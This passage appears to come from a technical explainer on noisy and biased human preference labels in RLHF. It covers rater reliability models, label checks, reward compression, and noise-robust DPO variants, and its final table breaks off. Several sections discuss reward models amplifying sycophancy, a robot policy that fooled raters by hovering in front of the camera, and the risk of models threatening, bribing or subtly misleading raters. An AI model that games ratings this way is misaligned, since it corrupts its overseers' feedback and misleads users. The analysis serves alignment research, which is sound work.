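The entries are probabilities of choosing the response with the higher reward. A rater with a high temperature gets obvious pairs right but struggles with close ones, as a person with limited expertise might. An inattentive rater gets 22% of the obvious pairs wrong, because they sometimes choose at random regardless of the answers' content. Better training might help the rater with a high temperature, but the inattentive rater needs an incentive to pay attention.

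Estimating temperatures requires knowing the rewards, and vice versa, so the circularity returns. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, handle it much as Dawid and Skene did. Their algorithm updates the reward parameters while holding reliability fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. It calculates reliability from a rater's background, such as age and education, rather than fitting a separate number for each person. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so they fix one part of the reliability formula in advance. Unlike Dawid–Skene, their approach can work when each pair has only one label, because the reward model connects judgments of different pairs.

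A developer can use estimates of reliability to decide which raters to ask. Under the temperature model, one label from a rater with temperature $T$ provides $\sigma(d/T)(1-\sigma(d/T))/T^2$ of information about a reward difference $d$. When two answers are nearly equal, a label from a rater with a temperature of 2 provides a quarter as much information as one from a rater with a temperature of 1. But when the true difference is 4, the less reliable rater's label provides about 50% more information. The more reliable rater picks the better answer 98% of the time, so their labels show which answer is better but give little information about how much better it is.

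Liu, Shi and Sun note that many methods for selecting raters assume each rater is equally expert on every topic. But a person may judge code well and poetry badly, and a single reliability score can't represent that. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt, and one method chooses the prompts and the raters together.

### Gold questions, expert review and repeated items

Developers can also check raters directly. They can mix in gold questions, which have known answers, ask an expert to label some of the same pairs, or give the rater some pairs twice. The attentiveness model allows a comparison of these methods, because in each case the probability that a checked label passes has the same form:

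$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1+k\eta}{2}$$

Here $k$ measures how informative a check is. $k$ is 1 for a gold question that every careful rater answers correctly. An inattentive rater still passes it half the time by luck.

With expert review, a label passes if it matches the expert's. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that $k$ is then the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the probability that a careful rater prefers the left-hand answer and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does. If every pair has one answer that each of them prefers with probability 0.9, $k$ is 0.64. If that probability is 0.6, $k$ drops to 0.04, and agreement with the expert is almost no evidence of attention, because a careful rater can disagree with a careful expert when the pair is a close call.

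Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the lowest error that any expert check could achieve on four preference datasets, even if the expert knew the true preference probabilities. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to bring the error down to a reasonable level. Skywork, where most preferences are clear, needed far fewer. These counts depend on the accuracy of the probabilities, which were estimated from reward models and from scores in the datasets. A rater might label 1,000 pairs a week, and checking several hundred of them would take so much of an expert's time that the company could have the expert do the labeling instead, though someone would also have to check the expert's work.

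Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend measuring self-consistency instead, by giving raters some pairs twice and counting how often they make the same choice. They assume a careful rater changes their answer with probability $\delta/2$, so $k$ is $1-\delta$. Self-consistency beats a comparison with an expert's labels when $1-\delta$ is greater than the expert's $k$, which is likely if raters have stable opinions but often disagree with one another. In simulations on two datasets, self-consistency outperformed even the theoretical limit for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. It can do this because a repeated label is new data that the expert doesn't have.

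The number of checks depends heavily on $k$. The model gives these numbers for telling a rater with an attentiveness of 0.8 from a fully attentive one, if the chances of the two possible mistakes may add up to 10%:

| Check | $k$ | Labels to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions with obvious answers | 1.00 | 22 |
| Self-consistency, δ = 0.02 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Expert review, both choose the same answer with probability 0.9 | 0.64 | about 440 |
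| Self-consistency, δ = 0.64 | 0.36 | about 1,900 |

The value of 0.02 comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who assume it rather than measure it in their main simulations of pay contracts based on these checks. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply 0.64 if all the participants were fully attentive. That is probably too pessimistic for a choice between two answers, because the study also allowed ties. But it shows how much the case for self-consistency depends on an untested number. At 0.64, expert review would be better whenever the expert and the rater both favored the same answer with a probability above 0.8.

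Repeated items can also be used to estimate only the product of $\eta$ and $1-\delta$, so an agreement rate of 68% could come from attentive raters with unsettled opinions or from inattentive raters with firm ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues treat $\delta$ as the same for every pair, but the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent when their preferences were slight. A rater who received many close pairs would therefore look careless. Choosing clearer pairs for the repeats would reduce this problem.

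Gold questions have the best numbers in the table, but only because we assumed their answers are obvious. Few preference pairs have an answer that every careful person would accept, and those that do are easy. A rater with a temperature of 2 would pass nearly all of them and still be unreliable on close pairs. Self-consistency checks miss biases that a rater applies every time. Someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice, but would fail a gold question in which the longer answer is plainly worse. The two checks therefore work well together, and neither takes much of an expert's time once the gold questions exist.

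### When reliability estimates go wrong

Many raters contribute too few labels for a good estimate of their accuracy. Out of ten checked labels, a rater whose accuracy is 0.8 gets six or fewer right 12% of the time, and a rater whose accuracy is 0.6 gets eight or more right 17% of the time. A developer who dismissed raters based on ten labels would therefore lose some good raters and keep some bad ones.

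Small samples cause a problem for EM. If a rater's ten labels all match the starting guess, the accuracy step gives that rater an accuracy of 1. The weight $\log(p/(1-p))$ is then infinite, so that rater's labels alone decide every pair the rater labeled, and the next accuracy step returns 1 again. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every accuracy a small distance away from 0 and 1. They also mention using a prior, which has much the same effect as adding a few imaginary right and wrong labels to each rater's record.

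Their guarantee also assumes far more data than most developers have. All $n$ raters must label every item, and the number of items, $m$, must be at least $n^2 \log m$. For 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that means more than 15,000 items, each with 40 labels. The method can work with less data, but it can't estimate anything from pairs with a single label each.

Shared errors do more damage, because agreement between raters is counted as accuracy. If rater C copies rater B in the earlier example, the accuracies of A, B and C are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, but B and C now agree on all 100 pairs and disagree with A on 42. B and C always form the majority, so the first accuracy step gives them both a perfect score and gives A 0.58, and further rounds change nothing. A was right on 36 of the 42 disputed pairs. A misreading or bias that B and C shared could have the same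 effect.

A majority vote would make the same mistakes here, but in a larger group the weighted vote can do worse. If two raters copy each other and their accuracies are overestimated at 0.95, their combined weight is 5.9. That is enough to overrule three independent raters with accuracies of 0.8 and a combined weight of 4.2, who would have won a majority vote.

Reliability estimates can also penalize people for having unusual tastes. Suppose half of the pairs differ in accuracy and half in style. All the raters are careful and choose the more accurate answer 95% of the time. On style, 80% of raters choose the shorter answer in 95% of pairs, and the other 20% choose the longer answer equally often. A method that assumes each pair has one correct label will treat the majority's taste as correct. Raters in the minority then seem to be right on 95% of the accuracy pairs and 5% of the style pairs,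 or 50% overall. Dawid–Skene would give them a weight of 0, the same as raters who choose at random.

Asking raters to judge the same comparisons twice would distinguish a careful rater with minority tastes from one who chooses at random. The careful rater would repeat at least 90% of their choices, while the random one would repeat about half. Measuring agreement with an expert wouldn't help if the expert shared the majority's taste.

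This problem may affect the results that Liu, Lu and Sun obtained from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries. They fitted their model to 42,306 pairs and found that estimated reliability, which they call rationality, varied with the rater's background. It was higher for people aged 55 to 64 (by 0.283 relative to the baseline group), for people in the United States (0.158), and for those somewhat familiar with language models (0.203). It was lower for people who weren't sure whether they had used a language model directly (−0.079). Fluency in English made almost no difference (0.009).

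Liu, Lu and Sun interpret these numbers as differences in how reliably people judge. But their model has a single reward function for everyone, so it treats choices that don't fit that function as a sign of lower reliability. If Americans' tastes dominate the fitted reward, Americans will look more rational even if everyone takes equal care. The narrow confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they measure only sampling error and assume the model is correct.

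### Down-weighting raters or modeling groups

The case for down-weighting is strongest when a question has one right answer. Suppose the same 80% of raters remain, but the other 20% toss coins. On the accuracy pairs, the better answer now gets 86% of the votes instead of 95%, so a reward model trained on all the labels will underestimate the difference in quality. Giving the coin-tossers no weight corrects this. Down-weighting a mediocre rater also keeps whatever information they provide, while dismissing them would lose it. And it produces a single reward model that learns from everybody's labels, which is Liu, Lu and Sun's goal.

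The same procedure makes the outcome more extreme on the style pairs. With equal weights, the short answer receives 77% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.21. A policy that starts out giving each style half the time and trains on this reward with a KL penalty of 0.5 ends up giving the short answer 92% of the time. If the developer first removes the minority as unreliable, the short answer receives 95% of the votes, and the policy gives it 99.7% of the time. The one person in five who wanted more detail then hardly ever gets it, and the cleaned data contain no evidence of this group.

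The alternative is to give groups, or even individuals, rewards of their own. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a personalized model in which the reward is

$$r(v,x,y) = v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$$

where $v$ is a list of facts about the rater, $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features of the response, and the matrix $\Theta$ specifies how much each fact changes the value of each feature. It could record, for instance, that beginners value explanation more than experts do. The matrix has low rank, meaning that a few underlying dimensions account for the differences between people, so the model can learn from sparse data by combining the labels of similar raters.

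Entirely separate models for each group need more data. Estimates for a group that supplies 20% of the labels have about 2.2 times the standard error of a shared reward fitted to the whole dataset. The developer also has to define the groups, and nationality or age may be a poor guide to whether someone likes long answers. If a group of raters shares a mistake, such as belief in a popular myth, a separate model will learn it as a preference and reward answers that repeat it.

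Reliability and taste don't have to compete for the same parameter. A developer could estimate each rater's attentiveness from repeated items and gold questions, and let the reward differ between groups only on matters of taste:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, j) = \eta_j\,\sigma\big(r_{g}(x,y_1)-r_{g}(x,y_2)\big) + \frac{1-\eta_j}{2}$$

where $g$ is the group to which rater $j$ belongs. In the style example, this would keep the careful minority and discount the coin-tossers. It would still leave the developer to decide which questions are matters of taste, and whose reward to use when the policy answers someone whose group is unknown. Liu, Shi and Sun consider this choice of target the central statistical challenge in handling differences between raters. The candidates include an average over everyone, a reward for each subgroup, a personal reward, and a compromise that no group finds very bad.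 More accurate estimates of reliability would not settle which of these to train on.

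## What rater noise does to a learned reward

In this section, "reward" means the training score. The simplest way to use preference labels is to pool them all and fit one reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. What the model learns then depends on which labels are wrong. If every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, the differences between rewards shrink but their order mostly stays the same. Errors that are more common on some kinds of pairs can reverse the order, and if the errors all lean the same way, the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

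### Random flips

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and random errors then reverse a share ε of the recorded labels. A label can favor A because the rater preferred A and no error occurred, or because the rater preferred B and an error reversed the label. Adding the two cases, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do, gives the probability that a recorded label favors A:

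$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If ε is 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 is recorded as 0.74. A reward model with enough data learns the recorded probability, so the gap between the two rewards falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. For a closer pair, where $p$ is 0.6, the recorded probability is 0.56 and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. The formula is the same as in the attentiveness model, with η equal to 1 − 2ε, because a rater who tosses a coin is wrong half the time.

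Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as ε is below 0.5, the two sides have the same sign, so the answer that careful raters favor also wins most of the recorded comparisons. But noise shrinks the reward gaps between answers unevenly. A small gap is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 when ε is 0.2. A large gap shrinks proportionally more, because the recorded probability can't exceed 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, no answer can lead another by more than 1.39 in a direct comparison, however much better it is.

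| Noise rate ε | Reward gap when p = 0.9 | Reward gap when p = 0.6 | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 100 |

The last column is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Noise multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε but hardly changes the random scatter in the vote, and halving the scatter takes four times as many votes. When $p$ is 0.6, a majority vote without noise needs about 90 labels to be right 97.5% of the time. It needs about 260 if ε is 0.2 and 2,400 if ε is 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for a version of DPO whose loss corrects for flips. Their result compares the amounts of data that guarantee a given performance, so the factor only approximates how much more data noise requires.

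A compressed reward makes the policy favor the higher-reward response less strongly. If the policy starts by giving A and B equally often and β is 0.5, it learns to give A 99% of the time when the reward gap is 2.20, but only 89% of the time when the gap is compressed to 1.05. Lowering β to 0.3 would undo the compression for close pairs, but would bring A's share in this clear pair back only to 97%.

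The compression doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores counts. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) concludes that a reward model only needs to rank answers as the true reward would, a property it calls order consistency. The paper proves that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also mostly agree with the true order. But the proof requires agreement with more than 85% of the labels, and InstructGPT's reward models agreed with 72.4%.

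The guarantee about order also covers only answers that raters compare directly. Suppose A has a true reward of 5 and B has 4. Raters compare A with a poor answer worth 0. They compare B only with a middling answer worth 2, and they compare the middling answer with the poor one. With an ε of 0.2, the gap between A and the poor answer shrinks from 5 to 1.36. The two gaps of 2 between B and the poor answer shrink to 0.99 each, or 1.97 in total. The fitted rewards therefore put B above A, although every label had the same chance of being wrong. Reward models depend heavily on indirect comparisons like these because, as Sun and colleagues point out, developers typically compare each answer with only one other.

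### Errors that depend on the item or the rater

Raters misjudge some pairs more often than others. Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. If the error rate stays below one half on every pair, direct comparisons still put the answers in the right order. But the reward gaps between answers shrink by different amounts, which can reverse the ranking of answers that differ in several ways.

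Suppose that accuracy adds 2.20 to an answer's true reward and friendliness adds 1.39. When two answers differ only in accuracy, careful raters choose the accurate one 90% of the time, and when they differ only in friendliness, careful raters choose the friendly one 80% of the time. But accuracy is hard to check, so errors reverse 30% of the labels on the first kind of pair and only 5% on the second. Pooling the labels gives:

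| Property | True probability | Noise rate | Recorded probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Friendliness | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.21 |

A curt but accurate answer has a true reward 0.81 higher than a friendly but inaccurate one, and 69% of careful raters would choose it. The learned reward, however, is 0.55 higher for the friendly answer. The raters had no bias toward friendliness, and all their errors were random within each kind of pair. The learned reward gives accuracy too little weight only because raters judge it less reliably. More labels of the same quality would reduce the uncertainty in the learned reward without correcting the ranking.

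Differences between raters can have the same effect, depending on who labels what. The flip formula is linear in ε, so if a developer assigns pairs at random, a pool of raters behaves like one rater with their average noise rate. If half the raters have an ε of 0.05 and half have 0.35, every pair has an effective ε of 0.2. But if the noisier half labels all the technical prompts, the reward model will undervalue whatever matters on those prompts. Random assignment prevents this, but it sends some pairs to people who know little about the subject.

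### Experiments with added noise

Researchers test these effects by corrupting labels on purpose. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering in dialogues. Scores from an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model defined true quality. The researchers raised the noise rate from 5% to 50% in five-point steps, creating errors by flipping labels at random, sampling labels at a higher temperature, or adding normally distributed errors to the gold scores. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's.

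Below a noise rate of 30%, the win rate fell by less than ten points for every ten points of added noise. Above 40%, it fell by 20 to 30. The trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half the time at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The data requirement in the first table suggests why the win rate falls faster at high noise. At 30% noise, 100,000 pairs are equivalent to about 16,000 clean ones, which may be plenty. At 45%, they are equivalent to 1,000. Gao and colleagues put the noise in commonly used preference data at 20% to 40%, so the top of that range is close to where the win rate falls steeply.

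They also found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise and concluded that the rate of noise matters rather than the type. A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes hurt. Removing pairs with close gold scores helped against the two kinds of noise that concentrate on those pairs, but not against random flips, which are equally likely for every pair. A developer would have to filter pairs using an estimated reward, since the gold reward exists only in the simulation.

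Sun and colleagues ran over 12,000 experiments on reward models, combining six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling answers, six levels of label quality, four dataset sizes, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. Their raters were also simulated. A gold reward model scored each answer, and the chance of a correct label rose with the difference between the scores, which gave error rates from 5% to 38%. They measured how much each learned reward model improved the answers when it chose the best of 500.

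They compared the usual Bradley–Terry model with a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook the Bradley–Terry models. This is surprising because the simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula, with a temperature that set the error rate, so the Bradley–Terry models had the right assumptions about noise. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the two methods learn from limited data, here 40,000 labels. Whether an answer won is a poor guide to quality across prompts, since it depends on the opponent, but this weakness doesn't show in best-of-N, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

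Sun and colleagues also improved their reward models by having simulated raters compare answers to different prompts. This helped most when the answers to each prompt were similar. Pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and the simulated raters made fewer mistakes when the difference was larger. Human raters might not make fewer mistakes on these pairs, because a gold model scores a poem and a history answer on the same scale and people may not.

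Small reward models also show the compression that the flip formula predicts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average reward gap on test pairs fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula puts the halfway point at 25% for close pairs and lower for clear ones, so the larger model's gap shrank less than predicted. This may be because the formula assumes unlimited data, while each model saw its data only once. HH-RLHF also contained errors before the swaps. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, swapping 30% would bring the total to 36%.

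The share of test pairs that the models ranked correctly barely changed. At 10% corruption the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, and at 30% it was still above 61%. A developer who watched only accuracy would miss the shrinking gaps. The reward also became more dependent on length. Its correlation with character count rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. In a best-of-64 test, the gain over random sampling shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, but the scores from every corrupted reward model still rose as it chose from more answers.

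Performance also fell with label errors in other experiments. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a Bradley–Terry model's best score on RewardBench declined steadily with 10% to 20% of labels flipped at random and fell to chance at 50%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) used errors that depended on the pair being compared and found that DPO and its variant SimPO lost performance quickly as the errors increased.

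Later evidence complicates the claim that only the noise rate matters. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Corrupting the clear pairs left the reward largely intact, while corrupting the close ones nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs swapped, the smaller model reversed 40% of the preferences it had learned from the original labels, compared with 20% after random swaps at the same rate. This may be because clear pairs resemble other pairs whose labels remain correct, while close pairs depend on subtler properties that few other pairs in the data reflect.

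The two results may be compatible. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, close pairs were noisier, but the better answer always had at least an even chance of winning. Wu reversed every close pair, so the labels in that group consistently favored the worse answer. A 30% rate of wrong labels can therefore describe noise that more data would overcome or a consistent error that more data would reinforce.

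### Rater bias and its amplification

A bias shared by many raters acts like a bonus for some property of an answer. If $f$ measures the property and $b$ is the size of the bonus, the probability of preferring the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + b\,[f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)]\big)$$

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $r + bf$, so the model learns that sum. The comparisons alone don't provide a way to separate $r$ from the bonus $bf$, and averaging doesn't remove the bonus because it is a systematic error.

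Some systematic errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model trained on graded labels and found that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly changed the results. By contrast, replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the model's average score on RewardBench from 0.843 to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757. A systematic bias does damage when it favors one kind of answer over another, as a preference for agreement does.

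Policy training can turn a slight rater bias into a strong one in the policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 55% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The reward gap is only 0.20, but a policy that starts by agreeing half the time will agree 60% of the time if the KL penalty weight β is 0.5, 88% if β is 0.1, and 98% if β is 0.05. Random noise would have moved the gap toward zero, whereas this bias creates a gap that favors the wrong answer, and a weaker KL penalty magnifies its effect.

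Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze when this happens. Sycophancy, in their definition, is agreement with a user's false belief, whether the user states it or merely implies it. Let $a$ be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user, and let $q$ be the share of agreeing answers from the starting model. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (they use the letter for its inverse), training changes the share by

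$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(a,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} = \frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}$$

The covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers to one prompt. $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the example, when β is 0.1, $m_1$ is 7.44 and $m_0$ is 1, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 88%.

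The factor $q(1-q)$ is small when the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but in the example a model that starts at 1% would still end at 7%, a small absolute rise that multiplies the starting rate by seven.

When the KL penalty is strong, only average rewards matter, so sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose correcting answers all have a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers have −1 and the other 5% have 3. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, and with a penalty coefficient β of 5, the policy's rate of agreement falls from 50% to 46%. With a β of 0.5, it rises to 95% because the policy shifts towards the few agreeing answers with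 a reward of 3, so a developer who compared only the averages would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average reward favors agreement exactly when the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive. The reward can therefore favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs and 2% of the time in a tenth, the average is −0.21. If the model fits imperfectly, the result is guaranteed only when the bias is large enough to outweigh the model's errors.

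Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They don't test this, but it would apply to user ratings, such as those that contributed to OpenAI's 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update.

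They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As N increased, best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A policy trained with a reward model was also more sycophantic overall than before training.

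The best-of-N result was likely, since a reward model that scores agreement higher in one set of answers will probably select agreeing answers from another. The 30% to 40% figure is more informative, but it describes the reward models, not the raters. Limited training data or reliance on a confident tone could bias a reward model toward agreement even if its raters were unbiased. Shapira and colleagues base the link to human judgment on an earlier analysis of preference data, which found that, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

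They also derive the smallest change to the policy that prevents amplification. It is made by subtracting a penalty of $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever the penalty is positive. In the example, the penalty is 0.20, the size of the original bias. The method needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. Users often imply their beliefs, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

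### Tolerance of noise and predictable rater error

Image classifiers can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labeled examples for every correct one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still got over 90% accuracy on test images. With ten digits, random labels are right a tenth of the time, so about 10.9% of the labels for each image were correct and each wrong digit accounted for about 9.9%. The classifier could learn from this lead of one percentage point, though training needed considerably more data.

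Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They consider networks whose estimates converge to the true probabilities as the data increase. If errors are equally likely to produce each wrong label, and the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes, such a network approaches the best possible accuracy as the data increase. With two classes, the noise rate must be below 0.5, which is also the condition for preserving the order of two answers.

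Networks can learn digits from labels that are mostly wrong, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that human raters' mistakes are still a serious problem for alignment. He says that these errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns perfectly from raters' feedback will learn the errors too, because a model that includes them predicts the ratings better. If the system then looks for the highest possible rating, it will find the situations in which people overrate what they see. Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks that a sufficiently powerful system doing this would be fatal.

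The classifier results concern a different kind of error, so they don't refute this argument. Priebe and colleagues assume symmetric noise. Rolnick and colleagues also obtained good results when errors favored easily confused classes, but the digit experiment worked because the correct label was still the most common. When most raters make the same mistake about an answer, the wrong label is the most common, and a network that resists random noise will learn it accurately. This happened in an early OpenAI experiment with human feedback, where a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to raters to be holding the ball.

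Whether the errors lead to disaster depends on how hard training pushes the policy toward them. The robot learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts from text written by people, and a KL penalty discourages it from moving away. This makes extreme strategies such as threatening or bribing raters less likely, because the starting model would almost never try them. Defenders of RLHF expect it to rule them out, but a large enough reward advantage can overcome the penalty. If an answer has a starting probability of one in a million and all the others have equal rewards, its probability reaches 50% once its reward exceeds theirs by 13.8 times β. That is an advantage of 6.9 when β is 0.5, but only 1.4 when β is 0.1. Subtler ways of misleading a rater probably have higher starting probabilities than threats, so they need a smaller advantage.

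The two sides also disagree about whether a reward model learns to recognize good answers or to predict what raters will say. Both fit the ratings equally well where raters are right, but only the second fits where raters are consistently wrong. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that training will therefore produce a model that predicts ratings. Defenders reply that training stops well short of a perfect fit, and that quality may be easier for a pretrained model to represent than a detailed model of human mistakes. The results of Shapira and colleagues fall between these positions, since the reward models favored correcting the user on most prompts and agreeing with the user on a large minority. This supports the claim that training can amplify a regular error, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with one.

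## Training objectives that allow for wrong labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats every recorded preference as correct. Many variants allow for wrong labels, and they differ mainly in what the developer must know about the errors. The simplest use one error rate for the whole dataset. Others estimate the probability of error for each pair of responses. Still others don't estimate error rates, and instead reduce the influence of labels that the model fits badly.

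### One known noise rate

Let $d$ be the amount by which the policy's implicit reward favors the response that the rater chose. DPO's loss on the pair is $L(w,l) = -\log\sigma(d)$, and its loss with the label reversed is $L(l,w) = -\log\sigma(-d)$. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO), which averages the two:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

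cDPO is a form of label smoothing, which treats each label as probably correct rather than certain. DPO's loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, but cDPO's loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)$ equals 1 − ε. If ε is 0.3, that minimum is at $d$ ≈ 0.85, and increasing $d$ further raises the loss.

Smoothing limits the damage from any single wrong label, but it doesn't undo the noise. Suppose careful raters prefer answer A 90% of the time and random errors reverse 30% of the labels, so 66% of recorded labels favor A. cDPO in effect applies the same noise again, and the policy learns that A is preferred with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.66, or 0.56. The reward gap between the two answers should be 2.20, but it shrinks to 0.66 under DPO and to 0.26 under cDPO.

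Robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average this equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose the correct label is $(w,l)$. The dataset contains that label with probability 1 − ε and the reversed label with probability ε, which swaps the two losses in the formula. The expected loss is

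$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l)-\varepsilon L(l,w)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(l,w)-\varepsilon L(w,l)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L(w,l) = L(w,l)$$

The terms in $L(l,w)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2$ is $1-2\varepsilon$.

The correction makes the loss much noisier. With an ε of 0.3, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the loss with the label reversed. If the policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.9, DPO's loss is 0.11 for a correct label and 2.30 for a reversed one. The corrected losses are −1.54 and 3.95. With 30% of labels reversed, they average 0.11, which matches DPO's loss for a correct label. But the gap between the two losses grows from 2.20 to 5.49, a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5, so the variance is 6.25 times as large.

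The corrected loss on a single pair also has no minimum, because as $d$ grows, $L(w,l)$ approaches 0 while $L(l,w)$, which is subtracted, grows without limit. Reversed labels on similar pairs should counteract this, but a language model can fit each pair separately and keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Overestimating ε has a similar effect. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.3, an answer that careful raters choose 80% of the time wins 74% of recorded comparisons, and the correction implies a true probability of 1.1, which no finite reward gap can fit. A developer could easily make this mistake because estimates of a dataset's noise rate vary widely.

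A third option puts the noise inside the logarithm:

$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

One objective is the exact negative log-likelihood of the recorded label, given a probability ε that the label is wrong. This loss is never negative, and with enough data and the right ε, minimizing it recovers the reward that clean labels would give. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this loss.

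The three losses give pairs different weights in the policy update, for which *When Human Preferences Flip* provides formulas. Suppose careful raters would always choose answer A, the policy gives it a probability of 0.9, and ε is 0.3. In the first two columns, a positive number is a push toward the recorded label:

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a reversed label | Average push toward A |
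|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| cDPO | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.32 |
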